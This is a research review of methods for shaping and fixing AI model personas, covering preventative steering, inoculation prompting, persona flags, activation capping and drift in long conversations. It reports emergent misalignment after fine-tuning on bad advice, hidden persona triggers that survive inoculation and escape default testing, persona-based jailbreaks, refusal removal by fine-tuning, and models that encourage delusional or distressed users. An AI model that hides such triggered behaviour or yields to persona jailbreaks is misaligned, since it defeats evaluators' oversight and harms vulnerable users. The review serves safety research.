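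Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on four datasets: bad code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. With no defence, an average of 18.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. LDIFS left the average at 18.8%, while inoculation prompting reduced it to 11.5% and preventative steering reduced it to 0.75%.

Losses on hidden states may still be useful here, even though LDIFS failed. LDIFS discourages change in every direction equally, and the trait accounts for only a small part of what changes in fine-tuning, so a penalty strong enough to block the trait might also stop the model from learning the task. A loss on the "evil" direction alone would be a better test, and the forced gradients suggest that it could work if it were weak enough to keep the text coherent.

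Researchers can remove a direction during training instead of adding to it. Nadaf subtracted the hidden states' components along the reckless persona's directions at every step, so the model couldn't use them while it learned. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, and removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Removing the persona's directions from the gradient of the weights had no effect, so the result depended on both which directions were removed and where.

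### What else the model fails to learn

Grant and colleagues measured how much the defences also suppress harmless traits by training on a version of the evil data written entirely in capital letters. An ideal defence would block the evil and let the model learn the capitals. On one set of questions, the undefended model scored 91.9 for evil and wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals. Preventative steering lowered the evil score to 37.5 and the capitals to 50.8%. Inoculation prompting lowered the evil score to 31.5 and the capitals to 54.8%.

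The two methods have similar side effects because Grant and colleagues chose settings that let through about half of the capitals. Their results for other settings, on a second set of questions, show the trade-off better.

| Defence during training | "Evil" score | Letters in capitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Vector, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Vector, strength 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
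| Vector, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Vector, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Vector, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Three prompts, one drawn per example | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One fixed prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

At low strengths the vector was fairly selective. A strength of 1 removed about a third of the evil and hardly any of the capitals. But no setting of either method removed nearly all the evil while keeping most of the capitals.

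One reason may be that every evil answer was also in capitals, so the model could link both to whatever was present only during training. In support of this, Grant and colleagues found that a fixed prompt that asked for capitals and never mentioned evil cut the evil score to 18% of the undefended level. With a different training recipe the score fell only to 79%, so the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained. A developer who uses a vector to keep flattery out of warm conversations could lose much of the warmth in the same way, especially if nearly every warm example also flatters.

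The vector still has to match the trait. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%.

Steering can also reduce a model's accuracy on newly taught facts. Two of the researchers who introduced persona vectors taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, with 20 rewordings of each. They expected this training to make the model hallucinate more, because new facts and invented ones are much alike to a model trained on neither. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. They then compared two ways of using a hallucination vector, each at the strength needed to bring hallucination back to its original level. Accuracy was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with plain fine-tuning followed by steering away from hallucination.

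Preventative steering was therefore by far the better of the two methods, but it still lowered the model's score by 14 points. This experiment applied steering to every layer, while Grant and colleagues steered only one, so the steering strengths aren't comparable.

The method seems to interfere mainly with learning material that comes with the trait or resembles it. In the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, the "evil" vector didn't stop the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, and its accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%. But on the legal data, the share of harmful answers to legal questions fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. That helps when the training data contains bad advice, but it would be a problem for a company that wanted the narrow behaviour, such as a villain who speaks only in a game. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative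 Persona Steering*, found that the method can also change how often models refuse harmful requests, even when general knowledge scores barely change.

The vector worked much worse in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training rewards the good ones. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model on school maths problems this way, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the "evil" vector at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38.3%. With inoculation prompting instead, it reached 91.0%. The vector probably does harm here because the model writes its own training answers and the vector makes them worse, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the answers already exist. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering's influence on the answers to vary the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, to try to produce a more lasting change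 than steering alone does.

### When the trait stays in the model

A defended model may have learned the trait but stopped showing it by default. Grant and colleagues noticed a mild version of this when they replaced the system prompt used in training with a different one. The evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 in the model trained with preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 in the model trained with inoculation prompting, but by only 6.7 points in the undefended model. Most of the evil behaviour that remained after either defence therefore depended on the training prompt.

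In a more worrying example, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that induce a Hitler persona, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In 9 of 10 training runs, the model did not adopt the persona without a system prompt. Various other system prompts still elicited it in those nine models, so a company that tested only the default behaviour would have missed it.

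*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour tend to put the model in hidden states close to those it had during inoculated training. Similarity of hidden states predicted which prompts would do this better than similarity of wording did. This is a correlation measured on two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, so it doesn't show that the hidden states cause the behaviour to return.

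Using the inoculation prompt more selectively may help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) applies it to examples that mix wanted and unwanted traits, but not to clean ones. This aims to keep the wanted traits while narrowing the range of prompts that bring back the unwanted ones.

Inoculation prompting also works only for traits that a prompt can bring out, which excludes behaviour that the model refuses to show or hasn't yet learned. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead put the trait in an *adapter*, a removable set of weights. They train this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Afterwards they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

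They tested this in nine set-ups, with unwanted traits that included sycophancy and poetic style. Three variants of the method had the best observed balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting came next, and neither was better than the other overall. The simplest variant left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than inoculation prompting, but it kept less of the wanted trait.

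A developer could also use an adapter that holds one trait as a switch, attaching it only when the trait is wanted. Riché and colleagues tested only models without this adapter. They trained the second adapter with the first in place, so the two should at least work together, but the first adapter's effect on a style in ordinary conversation would need a separate test.

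## Whether a persona can be treated as a single attribute

Ye and Cui could make Phi-3-Mini write about dogs or programming by overwriting sixteen numbers. The same training can be expected to work for a persona, such as "warm" or "our brand's voice", only if the persona resembles a topic in four ways. It must be one property rather than several, apply to every token that carries the flag, have reasonably reliable labels, and be missing from a good part of the training text. Developers can arrange the last condition, but the other three depend on what personas are like.

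### One flag for several traits

Each of Ye and Cui's labels is a single yes-or-no judgment about a reply. A persona might be patient, teasing and modest, but a reply can easily show two of these traits without the third. If the three always occur together in the training text, one label can cover all of them, but the model cannot learn them separately. If they sometimes occur apart, someone has to decide whether a reply that is patient but not teasing counts as showing the persona.

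Even a single trait may combine several attributes. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) extracted directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The directions were useful for detecting the traits, but the effect of steering along them depended heavily on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode it. One suggested reason is that each trait averages over dissimilar questionnaire items, so it may occupy a small subspace rather than one direction.

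Some traits are also easier to elicit than others. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), prompting for openness or neuroticism clearly raised the perceived level of that trait, while prompting for conscientiousness or agreeableness had less effect. If persona flags behave like prompts, a flag could produce some of its persona's traits strongly and others hardly at all.

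### Labels for tokens and replies

Ye and Cui gave every token of a reply the same targets. A persona can also apply to a whole reply, but it doesn't show in every token. For example, the code in a warm answer to a programming question should be the same as in a cold one. A high persona flag is harmless there if later layers learn to ignore it inside code, which they can do if the training text includes such answers. A persona can also lapse for a whole reply. When Xu and Sheng gave harmful requests to models edited for style, the models often produced a brief standard refusal without the style. Developers would have to decide whether a plain refusal in the training text counts as in persona.

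Persona labels are less certain than topic labels. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) had 59 people read dialogues and choose which of two speakers was, for example, more "outgoing, talkative and energetic". Their agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Averaging about twenty ratings per dialogue gave much more stable results, with a reliability of 0.90. But training needs labels for tens of thousands of texts, so a language model usually labels each text once.

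Random labeling mistakes weaken a flag. Suppose the target is 4 for warm text and 0 for the rest, and one label in five is wrong. With a squared-error penalty, the model minimizes the penalty by setting the flag to the average label, which is 3.2 for text that is actually warm and 0.8 for the rest. The flag is still higher for warm text, but the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.4. Systematic mistakes are worse because they change what the flag means. If the judge model mistakes exclamation marks for warmth, training ties the flag to exclamation marks.

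Some labels describe the writer rather than the text. About 16,000 of Cho and colleagues' training examples are Reddit comments labelled with the commenters' Big Five scores, so an extravert's comment about a broken printer is labelled extraverted.

### A flag that never changes

A company that wants one persona might fine-tune a model only on replies in that persona, with the flag at 4 throughout. The flag then acts like a *bias*, a number that a layer adds whatever its input. Suppose a later layer computes

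output = w × flag + b

where w is the weight on the flag and b is the bias, and the training text calls for an output of 2.

| w | b | Output with flag at 4 | Output with flag at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

All three settings fit the training text perfectly, but they differ in what happens when a developer turns the flag off. The token loss can't distinguish them, because the flag was never off in training.

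Gradient descent does favour a particular split between w and b, but the split depends on the flag's size, so it doesn't make the flag a reliable switch. The gradient on w is the flag's value times the gradient on b. If both start at zero and the flag is 4, w grows four times as fast as b. Its contribution, w times the flag, is then sixteen times as large as b's, or 16/17 of the output. If the flag were 0.5, it would supply only a fifth. A large constant flag could therefore become a partial switch by accident, much as removing the constant vector used in preventative steering changes a model's behaviour. In a real model, though, many other weights can also learn the persona, and the developer doesn't control how much of it ends up depending on the flag. Even if most of it does, turning the flag off leaves whatever the rest of the model happens to produce, because the training included no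 replies without the persona.

The representation loss doesn't ensure that the flag detects anything either, because a model can satisfy the loss by setting the flag to 4 at every token, regardless of the text.

The remedy is to train on text with the persona both on and off, preferably with the same questions answered both ways. If all the warm replies were about health and all the cold ones about tax, the flag could come to represent the topic instead of warmth. The prompt should also sometimes leave the persona unspecified, so that the flag adds information, as Ye and Cui's topic flags did.

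Reading even a well-designed flag can lower the loss only slightly. If half the replies are warm, the reduction is at most 0.69 for the whole reply, as in the dog and cat stories. In a 200-token reply, that averages less than 0.0035 per token. Most of the reduction probably comes early, because an opening such as "Oh, I'm so sorry to hear that" already reveals the tone of what follows. The same limit applies to each yes-or-no topic flag, and Ye and Cui's flags still worked in their examples, so a small reduction can be enough.

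### An auxiliary loss for nine personas

The closest large test of an auxiliary loss on personas, *Semantic Flow Regularization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different problem. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on several personas, changing the persona often changed the greeting but left the rest of the reply nearly the same. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 170,000 examples in nine personas taken from accounts on a large publishing platform. A language model rewrote each answer in all nine styles, and a judge model kept the best versions. The persona therefore varied while the question stayed the same, which avoids the constant-flag problem.

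The loss makes each hidden state in the last layer carry information about the text to come. A separate encoder, which stays fixed during training, turns the next 32 tokens into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises their meaning. A small added network, the head, is trained to predict this embedding from the hidden state.

Predicting it directly with a squared error would blur the personas together. If a formal continuation has the embedding (1, 0), a playful one has (0, 1), and the hidden state gives no hint which will follow, the best single guess is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither. Peng and colleagues used *flow matching* instead:

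1. Pick a random starting point z₀, and call the correct embedding z₁.
2. Pick a random fraction τ between 0 and 1, and calculate the point that far along the line from z₀ to z₁.
3. Give the head this point, τ and the hidden state, and have it predict the whole step, z₁ − z₀.

For example, if z₀ is (0, −1), z₁ is (1, 0) and τ is 0.25, the head receives the point (0.25, −0.75) and should output (1, 1). The loss is the squared distance between its output and the correct one, and training adds a tenth of this to the token loss. Because different points lead to different embeddings, the head can learn several possible continuations without averaging them. Peng and colleagues discard the head after training, so the finished model needs no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

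The result was compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SimCTG and contrastive decoding. SimCTG also uses an auxiliary loss on hidden states, but it contrasts the model's own token representations and needs no outside encoder. Contrastive decoding leaves the original model's weights unchanged and chooses tokens to which that model gives a higher probability than a smaller model does. Wording overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the nine replies to each question share sequences of up to four words. A larger Qwen model scored style and relevance from 1 to 5.

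| Method | Wording overlap (lower is better) | Style strength | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.452 | 4.243 | 4.661 |
| SimCTG | 0.487 | 4.381 | 4.420 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.432 | 3.748 | 4.504 |
| Semantic Flow Regularization | 0.418 | 4.401 | 4.666 |

The new loss did best on all three measures, but its average gain in style strength is misleading because one persona, which rose from 3.932 to 4.730, accounts for more than half of the total gain. Style strength fell slightly for four of the nine personas. SimCTG raised style strength almost as much as the new loss, although Peng and colleagues describe its scores as close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. Its disadvantage was that its replies were less relevant and more alike.

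The reduction in overlap looks more solid. It also appeared in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on PersonaChat, a public dataset, where overlap fell from 0.299 to 0.233. A judge from a different model family also rated the new method's style strength higher than ordinary fine-tuning's, 4.303 to 4.094. It is less certain that the random starting point matters for personas, because the evidence for its importance comes from programming tests, in which squared-error and cosine losses on the same embeddings did worse.

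The hidden states fit the idea that persona matters most at the start of a reply. At the third token, the variation between questions was 0.81 times the variation between personas after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.60 times with the new loss. By the fortieth token, the ratio was 1.10 for both models, so the hidden states varied slightly more with the question than with the persona. Some of the early difference between the two models may come from the different words they had already written.

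This result shows that an auxiliary loss on hidden states can make personas more distinct in a fairly large model, though unevenly. But the loss targets the meaning of the upcoming text rather than a persona label, and the persona is still selected by a prompt. Training therefore doesn't create a designated part of the hidden states that a developer could overwrite to change the persona.

### Five dials and a questionnaire

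FATE-5 comes closer to a dial. It takes five numbers from 0 to 100, one for each Big Five trait, and a small network turns them into a *soft prompt*, a sequence of 64 vectors that the model reads before the conversation as if they were tokens. Unlike the tokens of an ordinary prompt, these vectors need not correspond to any words. The model's own weights stay fixed at this stage, and training changes only the small network, using two losses:

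encoder loss = 0.6 × dialogue loss + 0.4 × survey loss

The dialogue loss is the usual cross-entropy on about 46,000 replies with personality labels. The survey loss is the cross-entropy on the model's response to a statement from a personality questionnaire, which has to be a single digit from 1 to 5. For a profile with extraversion at 75, the target answer is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 on a statement that an extravert would agree with, and 2 on one that an extravert would reject.

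This loss is computed on an output, so it isn't strictly an auxiliary representation loss, but it still shapes a representation. The gradient passes back through the fixed model to the soft prompt and then to the network that produces it. Training can improve the answers only by changing the soft prompt's 64 vectors so that the hidden states computed from them carry the trait values. The same vectors come before every conversation, so the trait values are also available when the model chats. LatentQA also trains hidden states through answers to questions, but it changes the model's weights.

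In a second stage, Cho and colleagues trained a small adapter on pairs of replies to make the dialogue more natural while keeping the traits. They then had two copies of the model with different random profiles talk to each other, and asked judges which speaker showed more of one trait, so guessing would be right half the time. The baselines include PsychAdapter, which adds learned vectors at the middle layers, and DPG, which generates small weight changes from the profile. Each cell below gives trait accuracy, then naturalness from 0 to 100, for Llama-3-8B.

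| Method | Language-model judges | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt with numerical scores | 63.7%, 39.4 | 73.3%, 74.4 |
| Steering | 77.3%, 2.6 | 78.5%, 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0%, 14.7 | 71.2%, 53.6 |
| DPG | 66.7%, 33.8 | 69.9%, 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3%, 43.0 | 78.7%, 67.8 |

FATE-5 matched steering on trait accuracy without ruining the conversation. It is less clear whether it beats a prompt. People found the prompted dialogues more natural, and so did the language-model judges when a second model, Gemma-2-9B, generated the dialogues. The language models judged 100 dialogues per method and the people judged only ten, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

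Without the survey loss, trait accuracy fell from 75.3% to 51.3%, about the level of guessing. So ordinary dialogue text with personality labels taught the soft prompt almost nothing that a judge could detect, and most of the improvement over guessing came from explicit questions about the traits. The labels attached to Reddit comments may be part of the reason.

On two questionnaires kept out of training, the trait scores implied by FATE-5's answers had a root-mean-square error of 10.5 points, compared with 20.7 for prompting and 28.9 for always choosing the midpoint. All five traits varied at once in this test, so it is some evidence that they can be controlled together. However, FATE-5 was the only method trained on questionnaires, and a model's questionnaire answers can match the target traits even when its behavior doesn't. The dialogue test scored only one trait per conversation, so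 it doesn't show whether raising extraversion also changed agreeableness.

### Where style sits in a trained model

Results from models trained without any such loss suggest where a style flag might go. Xu and Sheng's weight edit uses one direction per style, with the formula

new output = old output + strength × (amount along the direction) × direction

The edit multiplies what a layer already writes along a direction and can't add anything new. With a strength of 1.2, a value of 0.5 along the poetic direction becomes 1.1, and −0.5 becomes −1.1, which is further from the style. This limit fits the edit's failure with complex characters. An attempt at "a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids" gave inconsistent answers that lacked the expertise a prompt brought out.

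The edit lowered the average quality score on Llama 3 8B from 7.89 to 7.13 out of 10. The true drop may be larger, because the judge was also told to reward keeping to the style. Making the edit too strong produced incoherent text. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by about 3.4 points on both models tested, while most other benchmarks fell by a point or less.

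In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) located style more narrowly by computing persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and helplessness, and tracking them through the layers of two models. In each model, the vectors changed direction sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B). An attention layer consists of parallel *heads*, each of which adds its own output to the residual stream. In each of these two layers, the same three heads contributed most for all six traits. Zeroing the heads with the highest contributions in layer 20 and two other Qwen layers removed much of the prompted trait but left coherence intact, while zeroing random heads didn't reduce the trait.

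Steering only the three heads gave a better trade-off between trait expression and coherence than steering the whole residual stream. Izawa and colleagues measured the highest average trait score each method reached while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, the score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the residual stream after the feedforward network. Steering the heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons. One exception was hallucination in Llama, where steering the residual stream after attention reached 56.3 and steering the heads reached 38.5.

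They also found that scores on MMLU, a common benchmark of broad knowledge, moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent. A developer who trains a persona flag should therefore read or score whole replies as well as run knowledge tests.

An auxiliary loss could target the output of these three heads instead of the full hidden state, but the heads do not control persona as a single attribute. Each trait has its own vector, and the head with the strongest effect differs between traits. In two larger models, several layers contained such heads, so they may be spread across more layers as models grow. Finding the vectors also required text that shows each trait and text that doesn't, just as training a useful flag would.

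### Holding two attributes at once

A persona made of several flags needs them to work in combination, and prompting gives some idea of how hard this is. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters to write text at five levels of an attribute, either alone or with a second attribute also specified. GPT-4.1 then ranked the texts by comparing them in pairs. The figures below are rank correlations between the requested and judged levels for stories, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

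| Model | Humour alone | Humour with persuasiveness fixed | Clarity alone | Clarity with politeness fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 11B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The paper's title overstates the problem for Qwen, which could be funny and persuasive almost as easily as funny alone. But clarity was harder to control in all three models when the prompt also set a level of politeness, and in some tasks it was hard to control even alone. These models are small by current standards, so the loss of control may not be the same size in the strongest models.

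Steering has a geometric version of the same problem. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the cosines between tone vectors in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If the vectors are scaled to length 1, adding "concise" and "expert" moves the hidden state only 0.55 along each, while adding "casual" and "empathetic" moves it 1.46 along each. The same settings therefore give too little of the first pair and too much of the second. The vectors' lengths also differed, by up to a factor of 2.8 at one layer for a set of personality traits. Ghasemi and colleagues reduce the interference by rotating the hidden state towards whichever chosen attributes the current token lacks, within a subspace that contains all of the chosen attributes.

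Reserved dimensions avoid part of this problem, because the designer can assign "concise" and "expert" to separate dimensions, but later layers can still respond to them jointly. If the expert replies in the training text are nearly always long, the model has little chance to learn what a short expert reply looks like. Ye and Cui dealt with this for topics by drawing random subsets from a set of five, which gives 32 combinations. Ten traits would give 1,024, and some combinations, such as terse and effusive, may be impossible to write.

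## What it takes to fix a persona in a deployed model

A flag that switches a persona on in a laboratory test may not keep it on after release. "Fixing" a persona in a deployed model can mean making it last through hours of conversation, requests to be someone else, or further training. Each of these needs its own evidence.

| The persona should survive | Evidence that it does |
| --- | --- |
| A long conversation in which nobody tries to change it | Measurements at many points in realistic conversations, compared with equally long text that should have no effect |
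| Further training for some other purpose | The same tests before and after ordinary fine-tuning, on models with and without the control |
| A user who asks for something else | Attempts to talk the model out of the persona, along with harmless requests for another voice, which it may be right to grant |

### Who can reach the switch

When a company serves a model from its own computers, users only send text. The company can overwrite a flag or steer along a direction in every reply, and users can only get around this through what they write in the conversation. Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model, which changes the weights that the flag or direction depends on.

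If the weights are public, anyone who runs the model can do whatever its maker can, including setting the flag to zero. People with full access to a model can also remove all its safety filters by targeted fine-tuning (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*). The maker of an open model can therefore only choose the default persona, and because it can't make users apply steering, that default has to be in the weights.

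### How the assistant persona moves in conversation

The most detailed evidence about the first and third senses concerns the ordinary assistant persona, not one a company designed. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates this persona from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the persona vector procedure on a larger scale. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts for each of 275 roles, and also answered them in its default assistant persona. The researchers dropped the answers that didn't express their role, then subtracted the average hidden state for all fully played roles from the average for the default assistant. The resulting direction is the *Assistant Axis*.

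They also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, leaving out the default assistant. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Consultants and analysts were at one end, and ghosts and hermits at the other. The default assistant fell almost at one end of this direction but near the middle of the others, so these models seem to distinguish characters mainly by how much they resemble an assistant.

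In a test of what moves models along the axis, a stronger model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The next reply's position on the axis depended most on the user's latest message, whose meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the assistant end. Users moved it away by disclosing distress, pressing it about its inner life or asking for a particular author's voice. The movement was reversible. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information, and a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant's usual range. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the attempts, though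 it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. "Drift" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the model's position seems to depend more on what the user says than on how long the conversation has lasted.

Distance from the assistant end is a warning sign but doesn't measure harm. A model's position after one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question on the next turn. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

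Coding may also steady a model's persona less than those short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions with coding agents, mostly on software engineering and some thousands of steps long. At various points in a session, they asked an unrelated question in a temporary copy, so that the question couldn't affect the original. As a control, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after a long session.

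After one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner than they did after filler. The drop often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Sessions with shuffled or unrelated content had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real work in general rather than a particular history. One short reminder with an example restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, though placebo reminders suggested that almost any such interruption might help.

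The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured hidden states during coding tasks, while Ding and colleagues scored answers to personal questions asked afterwards. Naming a favourite language is also a much milder change than encouraging someone's delusions, and some companies might prefer a model that names one.

Personas set by a prompt can also weaken over a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because they pay less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. The prompt can also be lost. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents whose software failed to restore the system-level setup when a session resumed.

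An auxiliary representation loss could target this kind of drift directly. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) proposes one that applies at every turn of a simulated dialogue. A small network maps the hidden state into a space of sentence meanings, and the loss pulls the result towards the answer that fits the persona and away from the wrong options. If the scaled similarity is 8 for the right answer and 6 for a single wrong one, the right answer gets a probability of e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), about 0.88, and the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. This research method needs a known right answer for every turn.

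### Capping: benefit and cost

Lu and colleagues held models near the assistant end with *activation capping*, a form of steering that acts only when the hidden state falls below a floor:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the amount of h along the axis, and τ is the floor. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 2. A hidden state of (1, 0.5) has 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 along the axis, which is 1 below the floor. Capping therefore adds v once and gives (1.6, 1.3), which has 2 along the axis. A state that already had 3 would not change.

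Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the model. On 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona, these settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of it. Without capping, 65% to 89% of such prompts worked, depending on the model, so even a 60% reduction would leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

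Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly. But Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the layers and the floor using the same tests they report, so the trade-off may be somewhat worse on new prompts. The best floor was close to the average for the default assistant's own answers, so many ordinary answers must fall below it. The cap presumably nudges those too, even though Anthropic describes capping as leaving most behaviour untouched. The benchmarks suggest that this does little damage.

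None of the four benchmarks covers fiction or role-play, where the cap is most likely to degrade the model's responses. A user's request for a rougher, more ironic voice moves the model away from the assistant end, and the cap would pull it back. The cap still allows some role-play. Capped Qwen agreed to play the broker, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused the unethical requests.

The evidence for long conversations is a few case studies. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed they were awakening its consciousness, and in another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen hedged and Llama recognised the distress. The capped runs replayed the user's original messages, but a real user would have responded to the different answers.

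A company with its own persona would probably need a cap with a different direction and floor. The cap described here would interfere with a pirate, poet or comedian persona, because those roles are among the least like Qwen's default.

Developers could also turn the cap into a training penalty on hidden states that fall below the floor. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses the same floor for a training loss and a run-time cap, although its direction represents coherent English rather than a persona. Training might make the persona steadier without intervention at run time, but Lu and colleagues did not test this. They list using capping or preventative steering in production as an open challenge, and none of the three models they studied was a frontier or reasoning model.

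### What further training does to an edit

Ackerman's honesty-tuned models resisted later steering, but this doesn't show whether a persona survives further training, because steering doesn't change the weights. Glass and colleagues tested that survival directly, using steering built into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They weakened the refusal direction and, separately, strengthened the brevity direction. Their edit has the same form as Xu and Sheng's, with a minus sign when it weakens a direction.

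They then fine-tuned all the weights on general instructions and answers. About 0.1% of those answers were refusals, which worked slightly against the first edit. Each cell below gives the result for the original model, the edited model, and the edited model after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Answer length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97%, 8%, 63% | 82, 53, 53 |
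| Llama-3.1-8B | 96%, 1%, 51% | 170, 85, 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98%, 4%, 45% | 130, 76, 64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99%, 12%, 86% | 31, 17, 27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60%, 4%, 62% | 127, 72, 128 |

Refusal came back strongly in all five models. Brevity lasted in the three Llama models but mostly or entirely disappeared in the other two. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, both edits kept nearly their full effect. Glass and colleagues caution that the two experiments used different data, so the training method may not explain the difference.

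Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit, even in models that had returned to their original behaviour. It changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random directions, but the pattern of these changes was almost unrelated to what the edit had removed. The models must therefore have recovered refusal through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not identify.

The brevity result is harder to interpret. Every test prompt asked for a very brief answer, so the test measured how far a model shortens its answers on request, not its default style. Glass and colleagues show that unedited models gave much longer answers after reinforcement learning alone (96 tokens compared with 59), but they give no such comparison for fine-tuning. In two of the Llama models, fine-tuning made answers shorter than the edit had. The training data may have favoured short answers,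 in which case the edit explains less of the brevity.

A persona flag could fail in the same way as the refusal edit. The model might keep writing the flag correctly while its later layers learn to take the tone from elsewhere. Checking the flag's values would not reveal this, so developers would need to compare replies with the flag on and off after each round of training.

Anyone who trains the model further can try to protect its persona. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems and measured changes in dark personality traits, such as narcissism. Most training objectives caused modest shifts, many within the margin of error. The traits barely shifted when training also penalised predictions that departed from the original model's. This penalty acts on the model's outputs, so it can be applied without knowing where in the model the persona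 is represented.

### How companies make personas now

No AI company appears to have reported using an auxiliary representation loss to set a deployed assistant's persona. Guide Labs comes closest, since its chat product runs on a model trained with a concept loss, but its published demonstrations change individual concepts and do not set a lasting persona. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no company uses this method, because companies publish little about their work on personas. Lambert describes that work as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

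The published methods use prompts and training data. With Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic added *character training*, which is further training on examples of desired traits. In the version its researcher Amanda Askell described, the model writes questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. Anthropic later confirmed that it also trains Claude on a long document describing its intended character.

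Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of such a process (*Open Character Training*, 2025) and used it to give three small models eleven personas each. They began with about ten first-person statements per persona, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered questions in that character, and they trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones. They then trained it on 10,000 reflections it wrote about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had with itself.

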